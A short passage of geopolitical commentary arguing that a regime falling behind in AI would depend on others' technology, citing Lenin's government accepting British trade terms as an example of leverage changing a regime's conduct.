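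A regime that fell behind in AI would have more to fear from others and more to gain from their technology. Lenin's government needed trade with Britain and accepted British terms for it within four years of taking power, long before it gave up its hopes for world revolution. Similar offers could still change a regime's conduct quickly, but only while it needs something that others can withhold.
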